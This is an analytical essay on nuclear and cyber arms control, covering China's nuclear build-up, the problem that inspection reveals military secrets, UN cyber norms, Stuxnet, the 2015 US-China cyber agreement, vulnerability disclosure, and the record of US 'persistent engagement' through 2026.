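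Restraint on nuclear testing has also weakened, though it had not collapsed when New START expired. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996, and North Korea is the only country that has openly tested since 1998. Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2023. In October 2025 Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, although his energy secretary said that these would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin then asked officials to prepare proposals for possible Russian tests. In his Geneva speech, DiNanno accused China of a secret low-yield explosion in June 2020, which China denied. The treaty organisation's sensors can reliably detect explosions equivalent to roughly 500 tons of TNT or more, so they could miss a much smaller test.

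### China's small arsenal

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 and promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first. Over the next five decades it probably never had more than about 300 warheads, while the American and Soviet stockpiles together passed 60,000. China's first missile able to reach the whole continental United States, the DF-5, entered service only in 1981. China also stored its warheads separately from its missiles, so it could not launch a sudden attack. Its rivals promised nothing in return, and no other major power has maintained nearly unilateral nuclear restraint for as long.

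Poverty only partly explains why China's arsenal stayed small, because it remained small for years after the economy could have supported a larger one. In *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), M. Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros attribute this mainly to the beliefs of Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping. Both leaders thought that nuclear weapons were useful for deterring nuclear attack and resisting nuclear threats, and that a few survivable weapons would be enough.

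The small force did leave China exposed in its early years. American officials discussed attacking its nuclear sites before the first test, but President Johnson decided against it in September 1964. After Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island in March 1969, Soviet officials began hinting at a strike on China's nuclear facilities, and one asked an American diplomat how Washington would react. China had refused to negotiate about the border, but it agreed to talks that autumn, while its leaders left Beijing for fear of an attack. Michael Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010) concludes that the nuclear threats persuaded China to negotiate.

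But China conceded no territory in those talks, and its position improved when it reconciled with the United States in the early 1970s. It is hard to find a later case in which a rival extracted a major concession from China by threatening it with nuclear weapons. When the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, China's weakness was in its navy and air force. A larger nuclear arsenal would probably have helped China most in the 1960s, when it was least able to build one.

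China's restraint also made the American-Russian treaties easier to negotiate. The United States could accept equality with Russia at 1,550 warheads under New START because few people in 2010 thought it needed many more to deter China. China had never agreed to keep its arsenal small, so its later build-up broke no agreement.

### Why China began building

SIPRI's estimate of the Chinese stockpile rose from 290 warheads in January 2019 to about 600 in January 2025, then more slowly to about 620 in January 2026. In 2021 American researchers found three fields of new missile silos in commercial satellite photographs. China now has more ICBM launchers than either Russia or the United States, but far fewer warheads. Kristensen and Korda count 320 launchers for the silo version of the DF-31 and assign them only about 150 warheads. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 missiles into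 the three fields, though there is no public evidence that the missiles carry nuclear warheads.

One explanation for the build-up is that Chinese leaders came to doubt that their small force would survive. Suppose 100 Chinese warheads can reach the United States and an American first strike destroys 90% of them, leaving ten. If the United States fires four of its 44 interceptors at each incoming warhead, it can engage 11, so perhaps none gets through. With 400 warheads, the same 90% loss leaves 40, and at least 29 get through. *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (2023), by Henrik Hiim, Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan, argues that Chinese strategists feared American missile defences and precise conventional weapons, and also thought the United States had become readier to use nuclear weapons in a limited war. If so, American leaders could have slowed the build-up by limiting some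 of these defences and weapons.

American officials more often stress Taiwan. If China could destroy many American cities even after an American first strike, Washington might hesitate to defend the island or to threaten nuclear escalation. An arsenal that deters attacks on China could then also protect it in a conventional war it had started. Tong Zhao's *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) offers a third account, which emphasises Xi Jinping's belief that a larger arsenal will make the United States accept China's rise and treat it with more respect. If Zhao is right, American restraint on missile defence would have less effect on the build-up, because China's leaders want the arsenal for broad political reasons.

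China's forces fit the first explanation fairly well but do not exclude the others. China still stores most of its warheads away from their launchers, and it repeated its no-first-use promise in November 2025. But silos are fixed targets, and their missiles are safest if China launches them before the attacking warheads land. China is building the means to do this. The Pentagon reports that China's satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, while ground radars provide a second check. Launching on warning would make China's missiles harder to destroy, but its leaders would have only minutes to decide whether a warning was real, so a build-up meant to make retaliation secure can still leave both sides worse off in a crisis.

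China's build-up also puts pressure on the United States to deploy more warheads. Aiming two warheads at each of 320 silos takes 640, nearly half of the 1,370 on American missiles in January 2026. Planners who want to cover both these silos and Russian forces will ask for more. Russia would see the additional warheads as a threat to itself, whatever their intended target. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) warns that an American build-up would lead both Russia and China to respond.

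### Inspection as a source of danger

China has refused to join formal limits, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. A country with a small force also has a military reason to avoid such limits. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that two rivals can usually save money by agreeing to arm less, but seldom do because of the problem of monitoring. An agreement needs enough monitoring to reveal cheating, but monitoring also reveals things that would help the other side in a war. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring can reveal cheating without giving away too much, and often no such level exists.

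Inspections are riskiest for states with small forces. Suppose a state hides its missiles at many sites, one at each, and might also be hiding five illegal ones. Inspectors who visit a random fraction f of the sites find at least one illegal missile with probability 1 − (1 − f)⁵. To reach 90%, they must visit about 37% of the sites. A state with 400 legal missiles then exposes about 148 and keeps about 252 hidden. A state with 50 exposes 18 or 19 and keeps about 31 hidden. If the second state thinks it needs 40 hidden missiles to deter an attack, it has to refuse the inspections, even if it is not cheating. Moving the missiles after each visit would help, but only if the rival couldn't track them.

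Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. They calculate that these races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons by the end of 1991 but kept obstructing inspectors, partly because it feared that they would help the United States find Iraqi leaders and military sites. The fear had some basis, since American intelligence did use the inspections to spy.

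The 40% share measures how large these races were. It does not show that the same problem prevented agreement in 40% of rivalries, and three cases leave room for others in which it mattered little. A government's refusal of inspections is also ambiguous evidence. Moscow rejected inspections of its biological laboratories because it was cheating, but a state that feared only for its security might have done the same. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments often use negotiations to gain an advantage, so they may fail to agree even when inspection is easy. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe revised the theory to account for technology. They expect agreement to be hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is used throughout much of the economy and the armed forces, because inspectors then have to see a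 great deal.

Russia's behaviour in 2023 partly supports the theory. When Putin suspended New START, he complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian nuclear bases while helping Ukraine to attack them. Ukrainian drones had struck a bomber base at Engels two months earlier. But Russia had let American inspectors in for most of the previous three decades, and it was looking for ways to punish Washington for arming Ukraine. The theory explains China's behaviour better. It also implies that China's build-up could eventually make limits easier, because a state with a larger and safer force can show more of it with less risk.

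### The Shenzhen declaration

The United States, Russia and China would have to agree on whose forces to count before they could limit them. The United States wants China included, but China says the others should cut first. Lavrov said in Doha on 5 December 2026 that Russia respected the Chinese position and had no military alliance with China, while the United States was allied with Britain and France. In remarks reported by Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (2026), he said that Russia could not ignore the British and French arsenals, which SIPRI puts at 225 and 290 usable warheads. He also doubted that returning to the old agreements would be useful, although his government had been offering to keep their limits ten months earlier.

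When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said their countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026). Only the last of the four points in their joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), concerns nuclear weapons. It repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but sets no weapons limits and no date for the talks. Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

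Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, had recommended a similar step in July. She argued that without treaties the nuclear powers should reissue their past statements about the dangers of unrestrained competition and recommit to reducing the risks. Such statements have a weak record on their own. The same three governments, with Britain and France, had issued the sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats.

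The promise of a three-way dialogue was a modest change for China, which had long resisted American attempts to draw it into formal nuclear talks. Talks about risk also require less of China than talks about warhead numbers, because the three countries could agree to warn each other of missile tests or improve their hotlines without revealing where any missile is. Such measures would make a false alarm less dangerous as China moves towards launching on warning, but would leave all three countries free to add warheads.

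## Agreed restraint in cyberspace, 1998 to 2017

Cold War arms control worked best on things satellites could photograph, such as silos and submarines. Cyber operations, in which a state breaks into another country's computers to spy, steal or cause damage, leave almost nothing to count. Governments still tried to agree on restraint. Russia suggested a ban in 1998. In 2015, UN experts recommended voluntary norms, and that September the United States and China promised not to steal each other's business secrets.

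### Why cyber weapons are hard to limit

Many serious cyber operations depend on a flaw in software. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to get into a system, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Anyone who has an exploit can copy it in a second and hide it on a memory stick. If a government promised to keep no more than 100 exploits, inspectors could not tell whether it had 100 or 1,000.

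Inspecting a cyber weapon would also let the other side disable it. American inspectors could X-ray a Soviet missile container and leave the missile intact, but if they had seen a Soviet exploit, the United States could have fixed the flaw it relied on. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) gives this as a reason why verification is so difficult in cyberspace. It is an extreme case of the problem Coe and Vaynman described, in which monitoring reveals too much.

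Spying and attack also look alike until late in an operation. An intruder who wants to copy a power company's files and one who wants to cut off the power both begin by breaking in, collecting passwords and installing software that lets them return. Cutting off the power may then take only minutes. States will not give up spying, so they are unlikely to ban intrusion. A ban on attacks alone would leave intruders inside the networks, and a government that finds them during a crisis may reasonably assume they are preparing an attack.

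The victim may not know whom to punish either. Attackers can work through hacked computers in other countries and plant false clues. According to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, the company's investigators never find a "smoking gun" and have to accumulate evidence such as language settings and working hours. They often identify the attacker, but slowly. A government that wants to convince others may also have to expose its own spying.

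### Russia's proposal and American distrust

Lavrov (1998), in *Letter dated 23 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative*, passed on a warning from Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, that "information weapons" could be as destructive as weapons of mass destruction. In the attached draft resolution, Russia asked governments whether they favoured a legal ban on developing, producing or using the most dangerous kinds. The General Assembly adopted a resolution without a vote, with a vaguer reference to international principles in place of the ban. Tikk, in *Cyber arms control and resilience*, traces the initiative partly to Russia's worry about American plans for information warfare.

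The United States had the most advanced capabilities, so it had the most to lose from a ban that nobody could verify. It largely ignored the annual resolution for the first decade, according to Maurer and Healey (2016). American officials suspected that Russia wanted to restrict speech as well as hacking. In September 2011 Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a code of conduct for "information security". A later Russian draft was based partly on this code. Paul Meyer, a former Canadian diplomat, objected that the draft stressed control of information and gave states broad rights over their "information space".

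The United States preferred rules about behaviour, which did not require counting weapons. *Cyber Norm Emergence at the United Nations* (Maurer, 2011) describes a reversal in 2010, when the United States first co-sponsored the Russian resolution.

### The UN experts and their norms

The work fell to a series of Groups of Governmental Experts, small panels of officials who could issue a report only if all of them agreed. The first met in 2004 and failed to agree on a report. In 2013 a later group concluded that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies in cyberspace. A destructive computer attack could therefore be an illegal use of force even without a new treaty.

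The next group had experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. Its *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (United Nations, 2015) included 11 voluntary norms. Under these norms, states should not damage the critical infrastructure that provides services to another country's public, or attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents. They should also try to prevent malicious tools from spreading and encourage people to report software flaws. Washington had been promoting the infrastructure and emergency-team norms, according to CFR's *The 2015 GGE Report* (2015).

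The infrastructure norm restricted the use of cyber weapons, not their possession, which made sense because nobody can count them. But it covered only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a government that considered its own attack legal could ignore it. It did not forbid a state from breaking into a power grid and waiting there. The experts also did not create a body to judge violations.

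On 23 December 2015, six months after the Russian expert had joined the consensus, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. Ukraine blamed Russia, but American prosecutors did not charge Russian military intelligence officers over the attack until 2020. Russia faced almost no immediate consequences for attacking the kind of target the norm was supposed to protect.

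Talks among a new group of 25 countries collapsed in June 2017 over how international law applied to cyberspace. The United States wanted the text to confirm that states could respond to cyberattacks with countermeasures or in self-defence, and that the laws of war applied to cyber conflict. Cuba objected publicly that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations, and Russia and China reportedly agreed. The American expert, Michele Markoff, replied that the states refusing to affirm these rules seemed to believe they could act without constraint. Norms are weak if states may not punish violations, but a right to retaliate on disputed evidence favours the countries with the strongest forces. In 2018 the General Assembly restarted the talks in two competing forums.

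### Stuxnet

American support for norms also looked less sincere after security researchers discovered Stuxnet in June 2010. American newspapers reported in 2012, citing officials, that the United States and Israel had built this self-spreading program, but neither government has acknowledged it. The uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran was not connected to the internet, so Stuxnet probably reached it on a memory stick. It searched for a particular arrangement of Siemens controllers and recorded their normal readings. Then it changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while playing the recordings back to the operators. Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010.

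Stuxnet's designers showed some restraint. It infected about 100,000 computers but was harmless on nearly all of them, and it stopped spreading on a preset date in June 2012. Its defenders could also point out that Israel was considering a preventive air strike on Iran's nuclear sites, which would have killed people and might have started a war.

The benefit was modest, though. Iran replaced the machines and enriched more uranium in 2010 than in 2009. It also invested in its own hackers. American officials blamed Iran for an attack in August 2012 that erased some 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, and for a long campaign to overload the websites of American banks. These attacks probably had several causes, but Stuxnet was an obvious one.

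Stuxnet did not clearly contradict the 2015 norm, because it came five years earlier and its target, an enrichment plant, hardly provides a service to the public. That may have made matters worse diplomatically, since other governments could conclude that the norm protected American power stations but left the United States free to repeat its best-known cyberattack.

### The Obama-Xi agreement

The 2015 promise between the United States and China was narrower than the UN norms and was backed by the threat of American sanctions. For years Chinese hackers had stolen designs and trade secrets from American companies. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant traced much of this theft to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. The United States charged five of the unit's officers in May 2014, and in April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on hackers and the companies that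 profited from their thefts.

That summer, news reports suggested that Washington was ready to use the order before Xi Jinping's first state visit. According to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, Beijing responded by sending Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest officials, to negotiate. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) also lists a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue and a hotline, but no inspections.

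The agreement was reciprocal in form but required little of the United States. In The White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama said that his government did not spy for commercial gain anyway. Both countries remained free to spy for national security. In practice, China offered restraint in hacking in exchange for American restraint in sanctions. Washington could punish cheating with sanctions, without hacking Chinese companies in return, whereas it had no comparable threat against the Soviet biological weapons programme after 1972.

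FireEye examined 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that it believed were working from China or for Chinese interests. Of the break-ins, 182 were on American networks. Monthly counts from FireEye's data appear in MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016), FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) and Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* (2016).

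| Month | Active break-ins | What happened at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 | Mandiant exposes Unit 61398 |
| September 2013 | just over 70 | |
| April 2014 | more than 70 | The United States charges five officers the next month |
| Early September 2015 | 10 | Obama and Xi announce the agreement on 25 September |
| May 2016 | fewer than 5 | |

More than 90% of the fall came before the agreement. At 60 or more a month, the first year would add up to over 700 break-ins, so FireEye must have counted each of the 262 again in every month it remained active. Some of the decline may therefore have come from victims removing intruders sooner. FireEye could also see only part of the world's networks, although the heads of the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) reported a decline too.

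### Why Chinese hacking fell

The agreement cannot have caused a fall that came before it, but American pressure might have. The Christian Science Monitor's *Chinese cyberespionage is down. That's a win for Obama's diplomacy* (2016) argues this from the timing. The decline began soon after the charges of May 2014 and became much steeper in July 2015, once the sanctions powers were in place.

Others credit Xi's reforms at home. Some army hackers had apparently been working for private gain, and American prosecutors alleged that a state-owned company had hired Unit 61398 to build a secret database. James Lewis, a cyber policy specialist in Washington, told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the agreement because it wanted to modernise its army and reduce corruption. The anti-corruption campaign began in 2013, early enough to explain the fall, but the best-known military reform, which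 combined the army's cyber units in the new Strategic Support Force, came too late, on 31 December 2015.

A third possibility is that China moved commercial theft from the army to the more skilled Ministry of State Security. The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018), which summarises research on the United States, Germany and Australia, reaches this conclusion. Cloud Hopper, a campaign that security researchers traced to China in 2017, broke into companies that managed other firms' computers, and so reached many victims through a few targets. Dubber and Lazar list it among operations that moved hundreds of gigabytes of data without being detected in time.

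These explanations are compatible. American pressure and the anti-corruption campaign probably reduced the army's careless hacking, and the ministry's better methods probably hid some of the hacking that replaced it. Concealment is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Chinese hackers also seem to have turned to other countries. Segal cites the Russian security company Kaspersky, which found that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

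In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. This was hard to prove because the agreement banned theft only for a commercial purpose, and stolen navigation software, for example, can help both an air force and an aircraft manufacturer. CNAS (2018) found little evidence of intrusions that plainly broke the terms. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may never have meant to stop, or may have lost its reason to hold back when the Trump administration imposed tariffs and investment restrictions. If the second explanation is right, the agreement held for about as long as China benefited from keeping it. The United States still lost nothing by making the agreement, and probably gained a year or two of less theft.

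### Keeping or disclosing software flaws

A government can also hold back alone, by telling a software company about a flaw instead of keeping it for spying or attack. In the United States, officials decide case by case through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An agency that finds a new flaw submits it to a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies. The board considers how widely people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how much intelligence would be lost by disclosing it. It then decides whether the company should be told or the agency may keep the flaw, subject to yearly review. In 2015 the NSA said that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its own review, but that figure doesn't measure how dangerous the other 9% were.

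One of the flaws the NSA kept secret was in Microsoft Windows, and the agency reportedly used an exploit for it, EternalBlue, for more than five years. In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017, a month before the group published EternalBlue.

On 12 May 2017 North Korean hackers released WannaCry, which used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypted their files and demanded payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England. On 27 June Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, which combined leaked NSA exploits with a tool for stealing passwords. It spread far beyond Ukraine and cost the Danish shipping company Maersk alone up to $300 million. Dubber and Lazar put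 the combined damage from the two attacks at more than $14 billion.

Earlier disclosure would have given people years, rather than 59 days, to install the fix before WannaCry. It would not have prevented all the damage, since many owners never update their computers and NotPetya could use stolen passwords to enter machines that had the fix. Still, a state that keeps secret a flaw in software its own hospitals use puts them at risk if someone else finds or steals it.

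Intelligence officials reply that disclosing flaws disarms only the country that does it, because China and Russia would keep their own exploits. The evidence partly supports them. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders publicly disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile within a year, which would mean about 25% within five years. If rivals find the same flaws equally rarely, disclosing 100 of them would take only a few weapons away from a rival. But in another 2017 study, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are rediscovered each year, which would mean at least 56% within five years.

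Neither rate includes theft, and a thief can take a whole collection of flaws at once. Disclosure takes weapons from rivals, but it also protects the discloser's own computers from anyone who finds the flaw later. The officials' argument is therefore strongest for flaws in obscure equipment used mainly by a rival, and weak for a flaw in Windows. A state can disclose flaws in widely used software and keep some of those in obscure equipment, without giving up its whole arsenal.

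## Constant cyber operations in place of restraint, 2018 to 2026

For most of the 2010s the United States held back its military hackers. A directive President Obama signed in 2012 generally required several agencies to review, and the president to approve, cyber operations with serious effects abroad. According to C4ISRNET's *It's a new era for cyber operations but questions remain* (2018), Senator Mike Rounds complained that this had "virtually paralyzed" Cyber Command, the military's hacking organisation, outside armed conflict. In August 2018 President Trump replaced the directive with a memorandum, NSPM-13, that let him delegate these decisions to the defense secretary for particular missions. His national security adviser, John Bolton, said, "Our hands are not tied as they were in the Obama administration," according to the South China Morning Post's *White House authorises offensive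 cyber operations*.

Cyber Command called its new approach "persistent engagement". Its hackers would work continuously in foreign networks to disrupt attacks as close as possible to their source, before they reached the United States. During the congressional elections of November 2018 they cut the internet connection of a St Petersburg company that had spread propaganda during the 2016 campaign. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off an air strike and Cyber Command attacked Iranian military computers.

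### The case for constant contact

Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018) set out the theory behind the policy in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*. They argue that states are in constant contact, whether they want to be or not, because their networks are all connected. New flaws appear all the time, no defence works for long, and attackers can easily try again. A state that holds back in these conditions gets no restraint in return and lets its rivals gather small gains, such as stolen aircraft designs or weakened trust in elections, which add up to a shift in power without a war.

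Fischerkeller and Harknett did not expect constant operations to spiral into war. They borrowed the idea of an "agreed battle" from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who had noticed that enemies in a limited conflict often keep to limits that nobody has negotiated. They thought the limit in cyberspace was any effect equivalent to an armed attack. A state that crossed it would give its victim a legal right to respond with armed force, and would probably start a long, damaging cyberwar that settled nothing. Below that limit, states would try operations and learn from the response which ones their rivals would tolerate. Fischerkeller and Harknett cited three attacks believed to have caused physical damage, on a Turkish pipeline, Iranian centrifuges and a German steel mill, and found no extended escalation after any of them.

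The theory leaves a small place for restraint. A state that keeps losing ground might see a destructive preventive attack as its only option, so a state with a lasting advantage should hold back enough to keep its rival from becoming desperate. Fischerkeller and Harknett later expanded the argument with Emily Goldman in the book *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022). According to the Lowy Institute's *Binary error*, the book claims that ideas from nuclear strategy, including deterrence, do not help to explain security in cyberspace.

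### The critics' prediction

Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, objected within weeks of Cyber Command's announcement. In The Cipher Brief's *Triggering the New Forever War, in Cyberspace*, he wrote that the plan did not account for the possibility of failure, and that years of operations in other countries' networks would make miscalculation more likely. In *Rough-and-Ready Frameworks to Measure Persistent Engagement and Deterrence*, Healey (2019) explained that supporters expected negative feedback, in which American pressure leads rivals to moderate their behaviour, while critics feared positive feedback, in which each operation provokes a larger one. He acknowledged that there was no evidence for either side yet.

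Rivals can learn limits from each other's actions only if they interpret those actions correctly. Healey and Caudill (2020), in *Success of Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace*, doubted that rivals would do so, since states hide their operations and spying can look like preparation for an attack. The American and Chinese militaries had no direct contact about cyber operations. Russia or China might also doubt that complying would end American pressure, since sanctions and spying could continue anyway. The article listed five conditions for success and found only two, good leadership and trained forces, plausibly in place. It concluded that persistent engagement might encourage attacks.

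In a simple model, each side copies what it thinks the other did in the last round, and misreads a harmless act as an attack 5% of the time. After seven rounds, the chance that at least one side has made this mistake is over 50%. After one mistake, the two sides take turns retaliating, and a second can leave both attacking in every round.

Healey and Jervis (2020) argued in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* that the effect of cyber capabilities on stability depends on the circumstances. In relative peace, cyber operations can give leaders an option short of force, as in Trump's response to Iran. In an acute crisis, the same capabilities could tempt a state to strike early, before its rival finds the intruders and shuts them out.

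### What the data show

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness built the best-known early dataset of cyber incidents between states. For *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (2014), they searched public records for incidents between 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011. They found 110 incidents, involving only 20 of the pairs, and most did little damage. A later version, which Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen used in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), contains 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. A little over half were espionage, and about a tenth were attempts to damage or destroy something.

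Fischerkeller and Harknett cited this work as support, and it suggests that states avoid destructive attacks. But the data cover years when the United States was holding back, so they cannot show that constant American operations keep the peace. Valeriano and Jensen drew the opposite conclusion and recommended restraint. Public records also omit operations that victims never found or chose not to reveal.

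Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov tested whether cyberattacks change the course of a war already under way. For *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), they collected data on 1,841 cyberattacks and more than 26,000 acts of violence by the Ukrainian government and pro-Russian forces between 2014 and 2016. They then checked whether each type of activity helped predict what the other side did over the following days. Violence by one side predicted violence by the other, but cyberattacks did not. Hackers also had trouble responding to events on the battlefield.

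This is good evidence that ordinary cyberattacks don't intensify fighting, but weaker evidence about a first attack between two countries at peace. Still, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 fits the earlier pattern. About an hour before it began, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a commercial satellite network, which also cut off remote control of about 5,800 German wind turbines. Germany and its NATO allies did not treat this as an armed attack. Healey and Jervis could name only one main publicly known case of a state answering hackers with force, Israel's 2019 strike on a Hamas hacking unit, and Israel had given a warning so that the building was empty.

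### Games and surveys

In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described hypothetical attacks on the United States to a sample of Americans, varying whether the attacker used computers, conventional weapons or nuclear weapons but keeping the damage the same. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against an equally harmful conventional one. The public does not decide whether to retaliate, but a president under less public pressure to do so has more room to hold back.

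Schneider's later work is less reassuring. With Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, she ran a war game for 580 players, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a crisis with a nuclear rival. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disable the rival's nuclear command system, some learned that their own system was vulnerable, and others were in both situations or neither. Vulnerable teams did not rush to fire nuclear weapons, although some gave commanders more freedom to launch or automated part of the launch process. Teams with the cyber weapon planned more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces because they trusted the weapon to work.

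Together, the two experiments support Healey and Jervis's distinction. Most cyberattacks are weak provocations, but a secret ability to disable a rival's most important systems can damage crisis stability.

### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Two Chinese campaigns are the hardest test of persistent engagement. In May 2023 Microsoft disclosed that a group it called Volt Typhoon had broken into American critical infrastructure, including networks on Guam, which has major US military bases. The hackers were difficult to spot because they mostly used tools already on the computers and stolen passwords. In February 2024 American agencies reported that the group had entered communications, energy, transport and water systems, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. Many of these networks held little worth stealing, and the agencies concluded that China wanted to be able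 to disrupt them in a crisis or war.

The FBI removed the group's software from hundreds of hijacked American routers that winter, but the hackers soon began to rebuild their network. According to The Wall Street Journal, Chinese officials made ambiguous remarks at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, which the Americans took as an admission that the hacking was linked to US support for Taiwan.

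Salt Typhoon, a spying operation that became public in autumn 2024, penetrated at least nine American telecommunications companies. It took records of who had called whom and reached systems the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps. In August 2025 the FBI said the campaign had affected at least 200 American organisations and reached some 80 countries. The 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi did not cover the operation because it was limited to commercial theft.

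Neither campaign led to armed conflict. The United States imposed sanctions on a Chinese company it linked to Salt Typhoon, and may have retaliated in secret. But by February 2024, Volt Typhoon had been in some American networks for at least five years. It therefore got in within months of the policy change, if not earlier, and stayed through most of the period when Cyber Command was supposed to be stopping such operations near their source. This is good evidence that American operations did not deter or prevent the campaign. It is unclear whether they provoked it, since China's planning for a war over Taiwan is enough to explain it.

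### Did either side predict the result?

State hacking probably rose after 2018. The security company CrowdStrike reported that activity by groups linked to China grew by 150% in 2024, although it sells protection against hackers and part of the increase may reflect better detection. Russia's SolarWinds operation, discovered in December 2020, sent a corrupted software update to as many as 18,000 organisations. *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (Healey and Snyder, 2026) found no obvious reduction in hostile activity over eight years, and found that its consequences had worsened.

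The persistence theorists were right that constant operations would stay below the level of armed attack, but they were less accurate about what those operations would achieve. Cyber Command expected many adversaries to move resources into defence and attack less, and its strategy was meant to make most hostile activity inconsequential. Fischerkeller and Harknett had warned that rivals might at first respond with alarming attacks to frighten Washington into stopping, and advised policymakers not to lose their resolve. That advice makes failure hard to recognise, because an increase in attacks can be taken as a sign that the policy is working. Healey had asked in 2018 how long success should take and what evidence would show that the strategy had failed.

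The critics were right to doubt that rivals would back down, but the wider conflict that some of them feared has not happened. They also cannot show that American operations caused the increase, since relations with both China and Russia worsened for other reasons. Joshua Rovner defends a third account in the Texas National Security Review's *Policy Roundtable*, and it fits most of the record better. He considers cyber conflict mainly a contest between intelligence services, which spy on each other indefinitely without winning or going to war. Volt Typhoon does not fit this account well, because its apparent purpose was sabotage.

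The evidence suggests only that the United States could abandon restraint below the level of armed attack without starting a war, and that doing so has not visibly reduced attacks. Nobody has yet tested either theory in a serious crisis between the United States and China.

### American policy in 2026

Washington has since moved further towards offence. In September 2026 Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's senior cyber policy official, said that commanders wanted far more cyber operations than its forces could supply (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). She described them as part of ordinary warfare as well as a way to counter other hackers. Trump had said that a cyberattack caused the power cuts during the operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, although outside experts thought the visible physical attacks could explain them. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon cyber strategy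 expected as soon as next week, sources say* that officials were also preparing a strategy that emphasised offence and AI.

Healey and Snyder think the aim matters more than the number of operations. If both sides want only a good position in a permanent contest, each can stay within limits out of prudence, but if either wants dominance, the other has to take greater risks to avoid submitting. They quote a Pentagon official who said the United States "must dominate the cyber domain". Seeking dominance is also hard to reconcile with Fischerkeller and Harknett's advice that a state with a lasting advantage should hold back.

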